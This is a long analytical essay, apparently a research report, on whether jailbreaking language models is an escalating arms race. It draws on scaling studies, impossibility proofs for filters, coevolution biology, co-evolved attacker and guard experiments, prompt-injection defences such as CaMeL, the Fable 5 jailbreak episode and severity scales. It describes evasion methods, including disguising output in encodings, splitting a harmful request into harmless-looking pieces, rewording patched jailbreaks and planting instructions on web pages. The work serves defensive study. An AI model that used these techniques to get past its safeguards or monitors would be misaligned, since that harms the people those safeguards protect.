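Biroli's evidence comes from five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Curves fitted to at most 100 tries predicted the results at 10,000, which is a stricter test than fitting a curve to data already collected. But most of the experiments needed access to the models' internals. The mathematical model also doesn't cover attackers who learn from each failure, who can do better than independent guessing and whose success may therefore rise faster than either curve predicts.

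Errors by automatic judges are a particular problem in experiments this long. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in a thousand as a success, then after 10,000 tries per request it will report a success for nearly every request, even if the model never gave harmful help. Biroli repeated the analysis for two of the models with a second judge, and again with only the successes on which both judges agreed. This reduces the problem, but the judges may share some of their mistakes.

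### What the impossibility results rule out

Several papers claim to prove that some part of the defender's task is impossible. They use different assumptions, and each leaves different defences open.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can make the bad part's share very small but doesn't remove it. Prompt text that is more typical of the bad part makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. If the bad part starts with a share of one in a million, and each added sentence is ten times more likely to come from it than from the good part, the odds of bad to good are about even after six sentences and 100 to 1 after eight. Under these assumptions, if a model has a nonzero chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and reducing that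 chance only makes the necessary prompt longer.

The proof assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable sentence after sentence and that the model accepts a long enough prompt. It's an open question how well a real model fits this description. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) consider a censor that tries to block text by its meaning. They draw on a classic computer science result that no procedure can correctly determine what every possible program will do. If a model can write programs, no censor can always tell which ones are harmful. They also argue that a capable model can follow instructions to disguise its output so that only the user can decode it, and that a user can assemble a harmful answer from pieces that are each acceptable.

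This rules out a censor that is right about every text, but not one that is right about nearly all the texts people send, or one that blocks whatever it can't understand, though the second kind would frustrate programmers. A system that can give only answers from an approved list also avoids the problem of disguised output, but it can't do most of what people use chatbots for. The argument about assembling pieces is harder to get around, because a censor that sees only one piece may find nothing harmful in it. But users have to know which pieces to ask for and how to put them together, and the people who most need help may not know this.

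*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses standard kinds of cryptographic assumption about which problems take a long time to solve, and it assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model. A harmful request can then be hidden in a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter can't solve in time. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the model's output is intractable.

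The result is similar to the Base64 problem, in which a filter can't flag text it can't read, but more formal. Filters run on every message, so developers want them to use little computing power, which makes a gap between filter and model realistic. But the proof shows that such models exist, not that every commercial model is one. A developer could also give the filter as much computing power as the model, or rely on judgement inside the model, the approach Ball and colleagues favour.

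All three results rule out a kind of perfect security, but none sets a minimum success rate for real attackers. If the best attack anyone could find worked once in a billion tries, the model would not be perfectly secure, but someone sending one message a second would need about 32 years on average to succeed. The theorems don't establish whether a developer could make attacks that hard, and the success rates measured so far are much higher than one in a billion.

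## How far does the comparison with biological coevolution hold?

In coevolution, two species evolve in response to each other. A plant may evolve a poison, the insects that eat it may evolve a tolerance, and the plant may then evolve a stronger poison. Jailbreaking looks similar, since users copy and alter the prompts that work and developers change their models in response. Biologists have a standard test for telling whether the two sides in such a contest are escalating or cycling through the same traits.

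### The Red Queen and the life-dinner principle

The Red Queen hypothesis began as an explanation of extinction. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published it in 1973 in "A New Evolutionary Law". According to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms to argue that extinction rates stay constant over very long periods, so a group's chance of dying out doesn't depend on how long it has already existed. Suppose 10% of the genera in a family disappear every million years. Of 1,000 genera, 900 remain after one million years and 810 after two. A genus that has lasted 50 million years still has a 10% chance of disappearing in the next million.

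This is surprising, because evolution might be expected to make a lineage better at surviving. Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis to explain it, according to UChicago News' *Leigh Van Valen, evolutionary theorist and paleobiology pioneer, 1935-2010*. A species gets no safer as it adapts, because its competitors, predators and parasites adapt too. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

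For jailbreaks, the original law would predict that a prompt that has worked for a year is as likely to fail next week as one posted yesterday. The 2023 collections can't test this, because they record when people posted prompts but not when the prompts stopped working.

Few people who mention the Red Queen now mean a law about extinction. In *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis*, the science blogger rpg (2010) writes that Van Valen's details and even his original conception have largely been forgotten or superseded, while the broad idea that populations are always adapting has survived. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) challenge that idea in *Reining in the Red Queen*. They modelled three interacting species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes.

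The phrase "arms race" got its biological meaning from *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979). An adaptation in predators changes which prey survive, and the prey's counter-adaptation changes which predators do well. If each side keeps adapting to the other, the result may be runaway escalation. Dawkins and Krebs also suggested that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They called this the life-dinner principle, after a remark they trace to Aesop that the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner (quoted in Wiktionary, *life-dinner principle*).

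The principle sometimes favours the attacker. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* points out that a parasite that loses to its host generally dies, while a host that loses to a parasite usually just has somewhat fewer offspring. Selection is therefore stronger on the parasite.

### How biologists tell escalation from cycling

Biologists often reserve "arms race" for escalation, and call cycling "fluctuating selection" or, confusingly, "Red Queen dynamics". Someone who calls jailbreaking a Red Queen race could mean that neither side ever gets safer, that old attacks keep coming back, or only that both sides keep working.

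Whether coevolution cycles or escalates depends partly on how infection works. In a matching-allele system, a parasite has to match a host's genes to infect it. Parasites that match the most common hosts spread, those hosts become rarer, and parasites that match other hosts then do better. An old host type can return once its parasites have become rare. In a gene-for-gene system, some parasites can infect new hosts as well as all those their ancestors could infect, and some hosts can resist new parasites as well as all those their ancestors resisted. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* explains that biologists usually associate matching-allele systems with cycling and gene-for-gene systems with escalation, in which improved types repeatedly replace older ones.

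Both kinds of infection have counterparts among jailbreaks. A prompt that exploits one model's quirks and fails on all others resembles a matching allele, and a filter that learns to decode Base64 while still catching everything it caught before resembles a resistance gene in a gene-for-gene system. But the mechanism alone doesn't determine the outcome. Cycling can also arise without close matching, as the title of Best, Ashby and colleagues' *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity* indicates, and their work draws attention to the environment and the organisms' life histories.

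Biologists use a time-shift test to find out what is happening in a particular contest. They keep samples of hosts and parasites from several dates, often frozen, and expose the hosts from each date to parasites from earlier, the same and later dates. The table gives made-up infection rates for the two patterns.

| Hosts | Escalation: early parasites | Middle | Late | Cycling: early parasites | Middle | Late |
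|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Middle | 10% | 20% | 40% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Late | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 5% | 20% |

Parasites infect 20% of the hosts from their own time under both escalation and cycling, so testing them only against contemporary hosts can't distinguish the two patterns. Comparing neighbouring dates doesn't help either, because hosts from the middle period resist early parasites well in both. Over longer gaps, late hosts resist early parasites better than anything else under escalation, but have lost that resistance under cycling. This is why *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* calls for testing against several past dates.

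*Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* gives an example from phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers tested phages from days 4, 8 and 12 of an experiment on bacteria from three dates. The estimated chance of infection was 0.05% for phages from day 4, 0.4% for day 8 and 1.5% for day 12. It increased whichever day the bacteria came from. This fits escalation by the phages, although the difference between days 8 and 12 was not statistically significant.

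### Contests in flasks, trees and pond mud

Escalation in the laboratory may not last. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, studied the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage that infects it. They measured which phages could infect which bacteria over time and tracked a phage gene that affects infectivity. The escalation typical of short experiments slowed over time, while cycling continued and became more important. They connect this change to the trade-offs of being a generalist. If every further resistance makes a bacterium worse at something else, a bacterium that resists everything eventually loses to one that resists only the phages currently around it. Biologists have found such trade-offs in many systems, so Hall and colleagues suggest that arms races may generally turn into cycling.

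Some biological arms races end. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes early experiments with *E. coli* in which coevolution lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a full cycle is new resistance in the bacteria followed by new infectivity in the phages. The bacteria changed the surface molecules that the phages attached to, and the phages never evolved a way around the change. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin concluded that bacteria had more evolutionary options than phages. Such an end would refute, at least for those species, the claim that an arms race has to go on forever.

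Whether coevolution cycles or escalates can depend as much on the environment as on the organisms. Phages on horse chestnut leaves did best against bacteria from the recent past and worse against bacteria from four months earlier, which is the cycling pattern. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host-parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and Best (2014) found that giving bacteria and viruses more nutrients shifted the balance away from cycling and towards escalation. Perhaps well-fed organisms can sustain defences that hungry ones can't. If so, a developer with more money might be able to keep every old safeguard running, while one with less would have to choose among them.

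The best-known natural example comes from pond mud. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* and a bacterial parasite both leave dormant forms that settle in layers, so the mud preserves past generations of each, as a laboratory freezer would. In 2007, Decaestecker and colleagues revived fleas and parasites from different layers, each covering about two to four years, and exposed the fleas to the parasites. Parasites were better at infecting fleas from their own time than fleas from an earlier layer. According to National Geographic's *Mud time capsules show evolutionary arms race between host and parasite*, as the parasites became able to infect current fleas, they lost some of their ability to infect previous ones.

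The parasites' ability to infect fleas rose and fell without improving overall, but the infections became more severe over time. Later parasites produced more spores, and the fleas they infected had fewer offspring. The same could happen with jailbreaks. If the attack success rate stays at 5% while models become able to give much more dangerous help, the rate won't reflect the greater harm a successful attack can do.

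### Where jailbreaks behave like parasites

The comparison is weakest on variation, because attackers can plan. Mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism. Some automated attacks work roughly this way, by altering a stock of prompts and keeping the successes. But a person, or a language model writing attacks, can read a refusal and work out what to try next. Planning matters most when an attack needs two parts that each do nothing alone. If evolution proceeds by single small changes, selection favors neither part, but a person can try both together. Developers can also plan, by testing models against attacks that no outsider has used, whereas a bacterium that resists a phage it has never met does so only by chance.

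Jailbreaks inherit traits more as microbes do than as foxes do. People copy techniques between unrelated prompts, so a role-play prompt can pick up an encoding trick from a completely different attack. Foxes can't acquire genes from hawks, but *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae* describes phages shuffling modules to reach new targets, which is similar on a smaller scale. A parasite type that dies out is normally gone for good, but people write jailbreak techniques down and old jailbreaks stay online, so someone can try one again once a developer drops the defence against it.

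Jailbreak prompts undergo selection much as parasites do, since people copy the ones that succeed and abandon the rest. Models acquire resistance differently from living things. A resistance gene spreads over many generations as the bacteria that carry it outbreed the others, but a developer can update every copy of a hosted model at once. OpenAI seems to have done this in November 2023, when old jailbreaks suddenly lost most of their effect on GPT-3.5. Because the copies are uniform, though, an attack that works on one will probably work on all of them until the developer notices, while a parasite that infects one host in a varied population may fail on the next. Old attacks also keep working on copies of open-weight models that people run on their own computers, unless the owners install the update.

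Attackers benefit from shorter generation times, as parasites usually do. A user can revise a prompt in a minute, while retraining a model takes far longer. However, counting generations is less informative here than in biology, because one update can respond to thousands of attacks. When jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023, a detector that retrained itself weekly kept up with them.

How the life-dinner principle applies depends on whether the contestants are people or the prompts and models. If they are people, the developer usually has more at stake, because a hobbyist loses a few minutes to a refusal, while a company can lose its reputation to a successful jailbreak. If they are prompts and models, selection is harsher on the prompts, because a prompt that stops working is useless, while a model with a known jailbreak stays in service. I think it makes more sense to treat the people as the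 contestants, since they decide how much effort to make, but the principle is then about incentives and has little to do with biology.

### Is over-refusal a cost of resistance?

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the obvious candidate for a cost of resistance. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, a position paper without experiments, count it against the defender because a guardrail that stops every attack but refuses half of all harmless requests is not useful. Over-refusal could produce cycling only if resisting one more kind of attack meant refusing more harmless requests, and dropping the defence reversed this. Developers would then have a reason to drop defences against attacks that had fallen out of use, which would let those attacks return.

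The side effects measured so far vary widely between defenses. Back-translation damaged answers to harmless questions so much that no company would keep it running against an attack nobody uses. The November 2023 patch to GPT-3.5 blocked harmless questions only when they came with an old jailbreak, a combination hardly anyone sends, so the developer had little reason to undo it. Defenses also use computing power, because each additional classifier has to run on every message.

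Attackers also face a trade-off when they make prompts more general. A prompt with enough layers of disguise to get past many safeguards may confuse the model so badly that its answer is useless. Trade-offs on either side can slow escalation, so cycling would still be possible even if defences had few drawbacks.

### Evolving attackers and defenders together

Researchers can run the contest on a computer and save every generation. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained four attackers against four guards. The attackers rewrote harmful requests, and the guards decided whether to block each one before it reached a separate chat model. All eight were small sets of added weights on the same 7-billion-parameter model. An attacker earned a reward only if the chat model's answer counted as harmful, and the reward was smaller the more confidently the guards would have blocked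 the prompt. Every 50 rounds, the program replaced the weakest member of a population with either a slightly altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two.

The populations kept the strategies varied. Pahwa and colleagues say that a single attacker and a single guard tend to settle on one strategy, after which both stop learning. In the jailbreak experiment, the population of attackers used an average of 5.4 of the six families of technique, compared with 3.1 for a single pair.

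Their headline result is a fall in attack success from 36.0% to 4.6% on 1,725 test prompts, about half of them harmless.

| Guard | Attack success | Refusals of 250 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| WildGuard, an earlier published guard | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| The new guard before co-evolution | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| One attacker and one guard trained together | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Co-evolved populations | 4.6% | 3.8% |

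Ordinary training on examples accounts for 85% of that fall, having already brought the rate down to 9.2%. Coevolution then halved the remaining rate. The added resistance came with only about one extra refusal among the 250 safe prompts, so the trade-off that might drive cycling barely appeared. The test prompts were also static, so these figures don't measure how well the guard resists attackers that adapt to it.

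In a separate set of tests, similar to a time-shift test, Pahwa and colleagues saved attackers and guards partway through training and matched them against the final versions. The table shows the attackers' success rates for the pairings they report.

| | Attackers at 25% of training | Attackers at 50% | Final attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at 25% of training | Not reported | Not reported | 38.2% |
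| Guard at 50% | Not reported | Not reported | 31.5% |
| Final guard | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

These results show the escalation pattern. The final guard does best against the oldest attackers, so it has retained its ability to stop them, and the final attackers do best against the oldest guard. The attackers also improved against WildGuard, which was not used in training, with their success rate rising from 12.4% to 27.8%. Their success rate against the guards they were currently facing stayed at about 11%, with no clear trend, so that figure alone would not have revealed the escalation.

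The same method produced a fuller cross-table in another contest, where attackers hid weaknesses in software and defenders reviewed the code. Later defenders caught more of the weaknesses hidden by earlier attackers, and later attackers got more weaknesses past earlier defenders. Each side also showed signs of having specialised against particular opponents, so some specialisation may have occurred alongside lasting gains.

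There are good reasons not to extend this result to the contest between real attackers and defenders. The run lasted 1,000 rounds, and Hall and colleagues found that escalation is typical of short experiments and slows in longer ones. The attackers began with six known attack families and recombined them, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when someone invents a new one. The attackers also shared a base model with the guards, which gave them more information about the defence than an outsider would have.

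*CoDeL* (2026) reports a similar contest over prompt injection, and shows what happens when one side stops evolving.

| What evolved | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% after ten rounds |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0.0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The defender reached zero against fixed attacks because it had run out of new ones to learn from, so this result doesn't guarantee that it would resist a different attacker. Pahwa and colleagues found the same weakness in a guard trained against frozen attackers. The final attackers beat it 18.6% of the time, twice their rate against the co-evolved guard. The *CoDeL* curves are good evidence that each side can learn from the other, but they don't show whether the two sides are escalating or cycling, because none of them tests the final defender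 against attackers from earlier in the same contest.

A falling success rate can even mean that the contest has broken down. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) describes a failure called detachment, in which one population gets so far ahead that the other's results no longer show which changes are improvements. If every attack fails completely, the attacker has no partial success to build on. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) tries to prevent this by training the attacker in stages before the contest begins, so that the defender doesn't dominate. Human attackers can escape detachment more easily, because they can read about a technique that worked on another model.

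Training methods can also be designed to keep a defender from forgetting earlier attacks. In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), the program saves every successful jailbreak in an archive and retrains the defender on the archive and harmless examples. The spam filter that cycled in 2004 learned only from the latest round, so an archive removes one cause of cycling, but it doesn't protect against attacks that aren't in it. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that two earlier defenders, both trained against evolving attackers, remained vulnerable to a newer one.

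### A cross-table for deployed models

The same test would work on the models people use. Researchers would group attacks and models by date, say into six-month periods, and try each group of attacks on the models from every period, with the same harmful requests, number of attempts and judge throughout. Under escalation, the newest models would resist the oldest attacks best, and the newest attacks would work best on the oldest models. Under cycling, some old attacks would work better on new models than on the models released just after those attacks appeared. Testing one collection of attacks on several versions of a model, as Shen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, provides only part of this comparison.

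A few precautions would make the table easier to interpret. An old model may resist an encoded request only because it can't read the encoding, so each attack needs a harmless version to check that the model understands the format. The table should also show how often each model refuses ordinary requests, since a model that refuses everything would appear the most resistant to attack. The pond-mud study is a reason to grade how dangerous the successful answers are as well as count them.

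Stored prompts also don't change with the model being tested, so a table made from prompts alone would compare static attacks. To compare attackers, researchers would need to save each period's automated attack programs and their helper models, then let each program adapt to every model for the same number of attempts.

Raj and Deb point out that the computation needed to fill in such a table grows with the number of attackers times the number of defenders. This is a serious problem during training, when a program has to fill in a new table every generation, but less so for a single study. Six dates on each side, with 264 requests and ten attempts at each, would require 95,040 answers. Getting access to the old models is harder. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but outsiders lose access to a hosted model when the company retires it. For most commercial systems, only the developers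 could complete the table, and only if they had saved the old safeguards along with the old weights.

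## How far does the comparison with software vulnerabilities hold?

AI developers treat jailbreaks much like flaws in ordinary software. Some pay outsiders to report them, grade the reports by severity and call the fixes patches. In software security, whoever finds a flaw usually tells the program's maker privately and keeps the details secret for a limited time, often 90 days. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can refer to it the same way, and a severity score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). After the maker releases a patch, the finder can publish the details.

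Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that a huge number of programs relied on, went through these steps in late 2021. A researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported it privately to the tool's maintainers, and it received the maximum CVSS score of 10. The first patch was incomplete, so the maintainers had to release several more over the following weeks. But they knew which feature was at fault and could switch it off.

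### What is a patch for a learned model?

A chat model that answers a harmful request because it came inside a story has no faulty line of code to correct. The behaviour comes from billions of weights that also produce the model's useful answers. The developer can train the model on more examples, train a classifier to spot the technique, or remove tools the model could use to do damage. Training on examples protects against variants only as far as the model or classifier generalises. After OpenAI's apparent patch to GPT-3.5 in November 2023, small changes to the wording of old jailbreaks restored much of their success.

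Patches for models are also harder to test. A programmer can usually rerun the input that triggered a flaw and see whether it still does, but a jailbreak may work only some of the time. If a jailbreak still works on the patched model 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that 50 attempts will all fail. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 failed attempts in a row, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05, and that result covers only one wording of the jailbreak.

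Hosted models do have one advantage over installed software, because the developer can change a hosted model for everyone at once without showing anyone the change. People can take months to install a software patch, and attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to work out what the patch fixed.

How quickly developers can fix jailbreaks is disputed. Google has said that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines, and it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to deal with jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since a filter may quickly block a class of prompts while the underlying weakness remains for years.

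### Three contests that shrank

Some contests in software security have become much less one-sided. SQL injection, which researchers described publicly in 1998, has had a complete fix for decades. Parameterised queries prevent it wherever programmers use them properly. Injection flaws topped OWASP's list of web application risks in 2017, then fell to third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. These ranks are only a rough guide, because OWASP changed its categories and other risks may have grown. SQL injection hasn't disappeared, because the fix protects only programs whose developers apply it everywhere. In 2023, criminals used the flaw to steal data from thousands of organisations through MOVEit, a file-transfer program.

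Memory corruption flaws, which include buffer overflows, declined more slowly. Engineers first added protections that made the flaws harder to exploit but didn't remove them. One puts a secret value next to the data that controls the program and stops the program if the value changes. Another randomizes the program's position in memory so that an attacker doesn't know which addresses to target. A third prevents the processor from running anything stored as data, but attackers got around it by stringing together fragments of code already in the program.

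Programming languages such as Rust rule out most memory flaws before a program runs. Google reported in 2024 that these flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, while engineers kept finding and fixing flaws in the old code. Chat models have many layers of defense but no equivalent of Rust, because no known training method rules out a whole family of jailbreaks in advance.

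Phone jailbreaking, which gave chatbot jailbreaking its name, is the closest of the three in that the attacker is the product's own user. Owners of early iPhones jailbroke them to install software that Apple hadn't approved, and in 2010 and 2011 they could do it by visiting a website. Apple then added more layers of protection, until a jailbreak required chaining several unknown flaws. The broker Zerodium offered $1 million in 2015 for a way to jailbreak an iPhone remotely, and up to $2 million in 2019.

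High prices reflected strong demand for these exploits as well as their scarcity. They also gave finders a reason to sell a flaw quietly instead of releasing a free jailbreak that Apple would soon patch. Apple also added many of the features that people had jailbroken their phones to get, so fewer people bothered. Hobbyists mostly lost the contest with Apple, but well-funded spyware makers kept finding ways to break into the phones.

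Chatbot jailbreaks could become scarce in the same way if finding one took months of expert work and using it soon led the developer to block it. But a phone jailbreak depends on specific bugs in Apple's code, each of which Apple can fix permanently, while a chatbot user can try another wording with almost no effort.

### Prompt injection and the SQL precedent

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, because a language model has no built-in difference between commands and data. The NCSC recommends treating a model as a deputy that anyone may be able to confuse, and using ordinary software to limit the damage. For example, an assistant that reads email from strangers shouldn't have access to powerful tools. If a business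 can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

Training has reduced the risk in some models but hasn't removed it. In tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, 15 attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

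CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, gets a firmer guarantee from a form of privilege separation. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken so many image defences, were among the authors. The system works in three steps:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
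2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the pieces of data that the program needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps a record of where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

Suppose a traveller asks for a copy of her passport to be emailed to the address on a hotel's website. A hidden instruction on the website can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the website. The instruction could still cause the second model, which does read the website, to return a criminal's address. But the software records that the address came from the website, and a rule can require the traveller's approval before private documents go to an address from that source.

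On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email and making payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. Many banks would probably accept these drawbacks, but a company selling a cheap general assistant might not.

Like simpler forms of privilege separation, CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the data is true. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the rules ask for approval too often, users may start approving requests without reading them. The NCSC and CaMeL's designers disagree less than they seem to, since neither relies on the model to keep instructions and data apart. CaMeL shows that developers can apply part of the fix for SQL injection to systems that take actions, but it doesn't address jailbreaks.

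### The Fable 5 jailbreak

In June 2026, a single jailbreak led the US government to force a commercial model off the market. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5, which had more, to the public. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic.

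Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

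The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagreed about what had happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials told Axios they had spent hours that morning trying to get the model withdrawn. Anthropic's source said the government had given no details of the threat.

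They also disagreed about the jailbreak itself. Anthropic wrote in its 12 June statement that the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read code and fix any flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says it tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

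Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. According to David Sacks, the jailbreak got past the guardrails that separated the public model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

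Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had got the model to produce, while officials seem to have worried more about what someone else might get it to produce with the same method. Anthropic's evidence about the researchers' results is fairly strong, although the company ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The officials' concern is harder to answer without further attacks on the model. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing before the release had found no universal jailbreak, which is reassuring but doesn't rule one out.

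Anthropic's description of the affair as routine defensive work is also hard to reconcile with its own rules. In a later document about Fable's safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects to block. The demonstration may have been harmless because weaker models could write it too, but it appears to be the kind of output the safeguards were meant to stop.

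The government has published less detail about its reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. He also said other departments hadn't formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on very shaky legal ground because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

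Press accounts from the negotiations said officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, but the eventual fix was much more modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July.

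The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, whereas fixing a line of faulty code usually doesn't affect honest users. Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it had already made that margin unusually wide for Fable. The 99% figure also applies to the technique in Amazon's report and not necessarily to variations on it. The officials who lifted the controls had therefore accepted an ordinary, partial patch, along with Anthropic's promises to give the government earlier access to its models and report jailbreaks faster. We don't know whether the patch or the promises mattered more to them.

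### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. CVSS is a poor fit because it scores a flaw in a particular piece of software, while the danger of a jailbreak depends largely on what the model can do and what attackers could do without it. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for "Cyber Jailbreak Severity". Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score adds up four judgements:

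- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If there is no capability gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick way to block the technique. The rule against lowering the level restricts a developer who wants to play down a finding, but it applies only after the four judgements, which leave plenty of room for optimistic scoring.

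Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw would have scored high in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today, because every scanner detects it. Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10, and an unpatched server is as exposed as it was in 2021.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026. It grades four things from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the ends of each scale as follows.

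| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber-attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

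The first two scores measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Assessors add them to reach a rating from low to critical, but capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for that rating. To see why that matters, suppose a researcher spends a lot of money on computing and finds a jailbreak that gets a model to discover vulnerabilities and write malware as well as it would with no safeguards. At first, an expert has to steer every session. A year later, somebody publishes a program that lets anyone use the technique. Later still, free models will do the same work without a jailbreak.

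| | Newly found | Published as a program | Overtaken by free models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 12 | 9 |

If the rating were only the sum, the jailbreak would look worse at the end than at the beginning, even though attackers have no reason to use it by then. The ceiling prevents this, and the floor should keep the new jailbreak from being rated low just because few people can use it yet.

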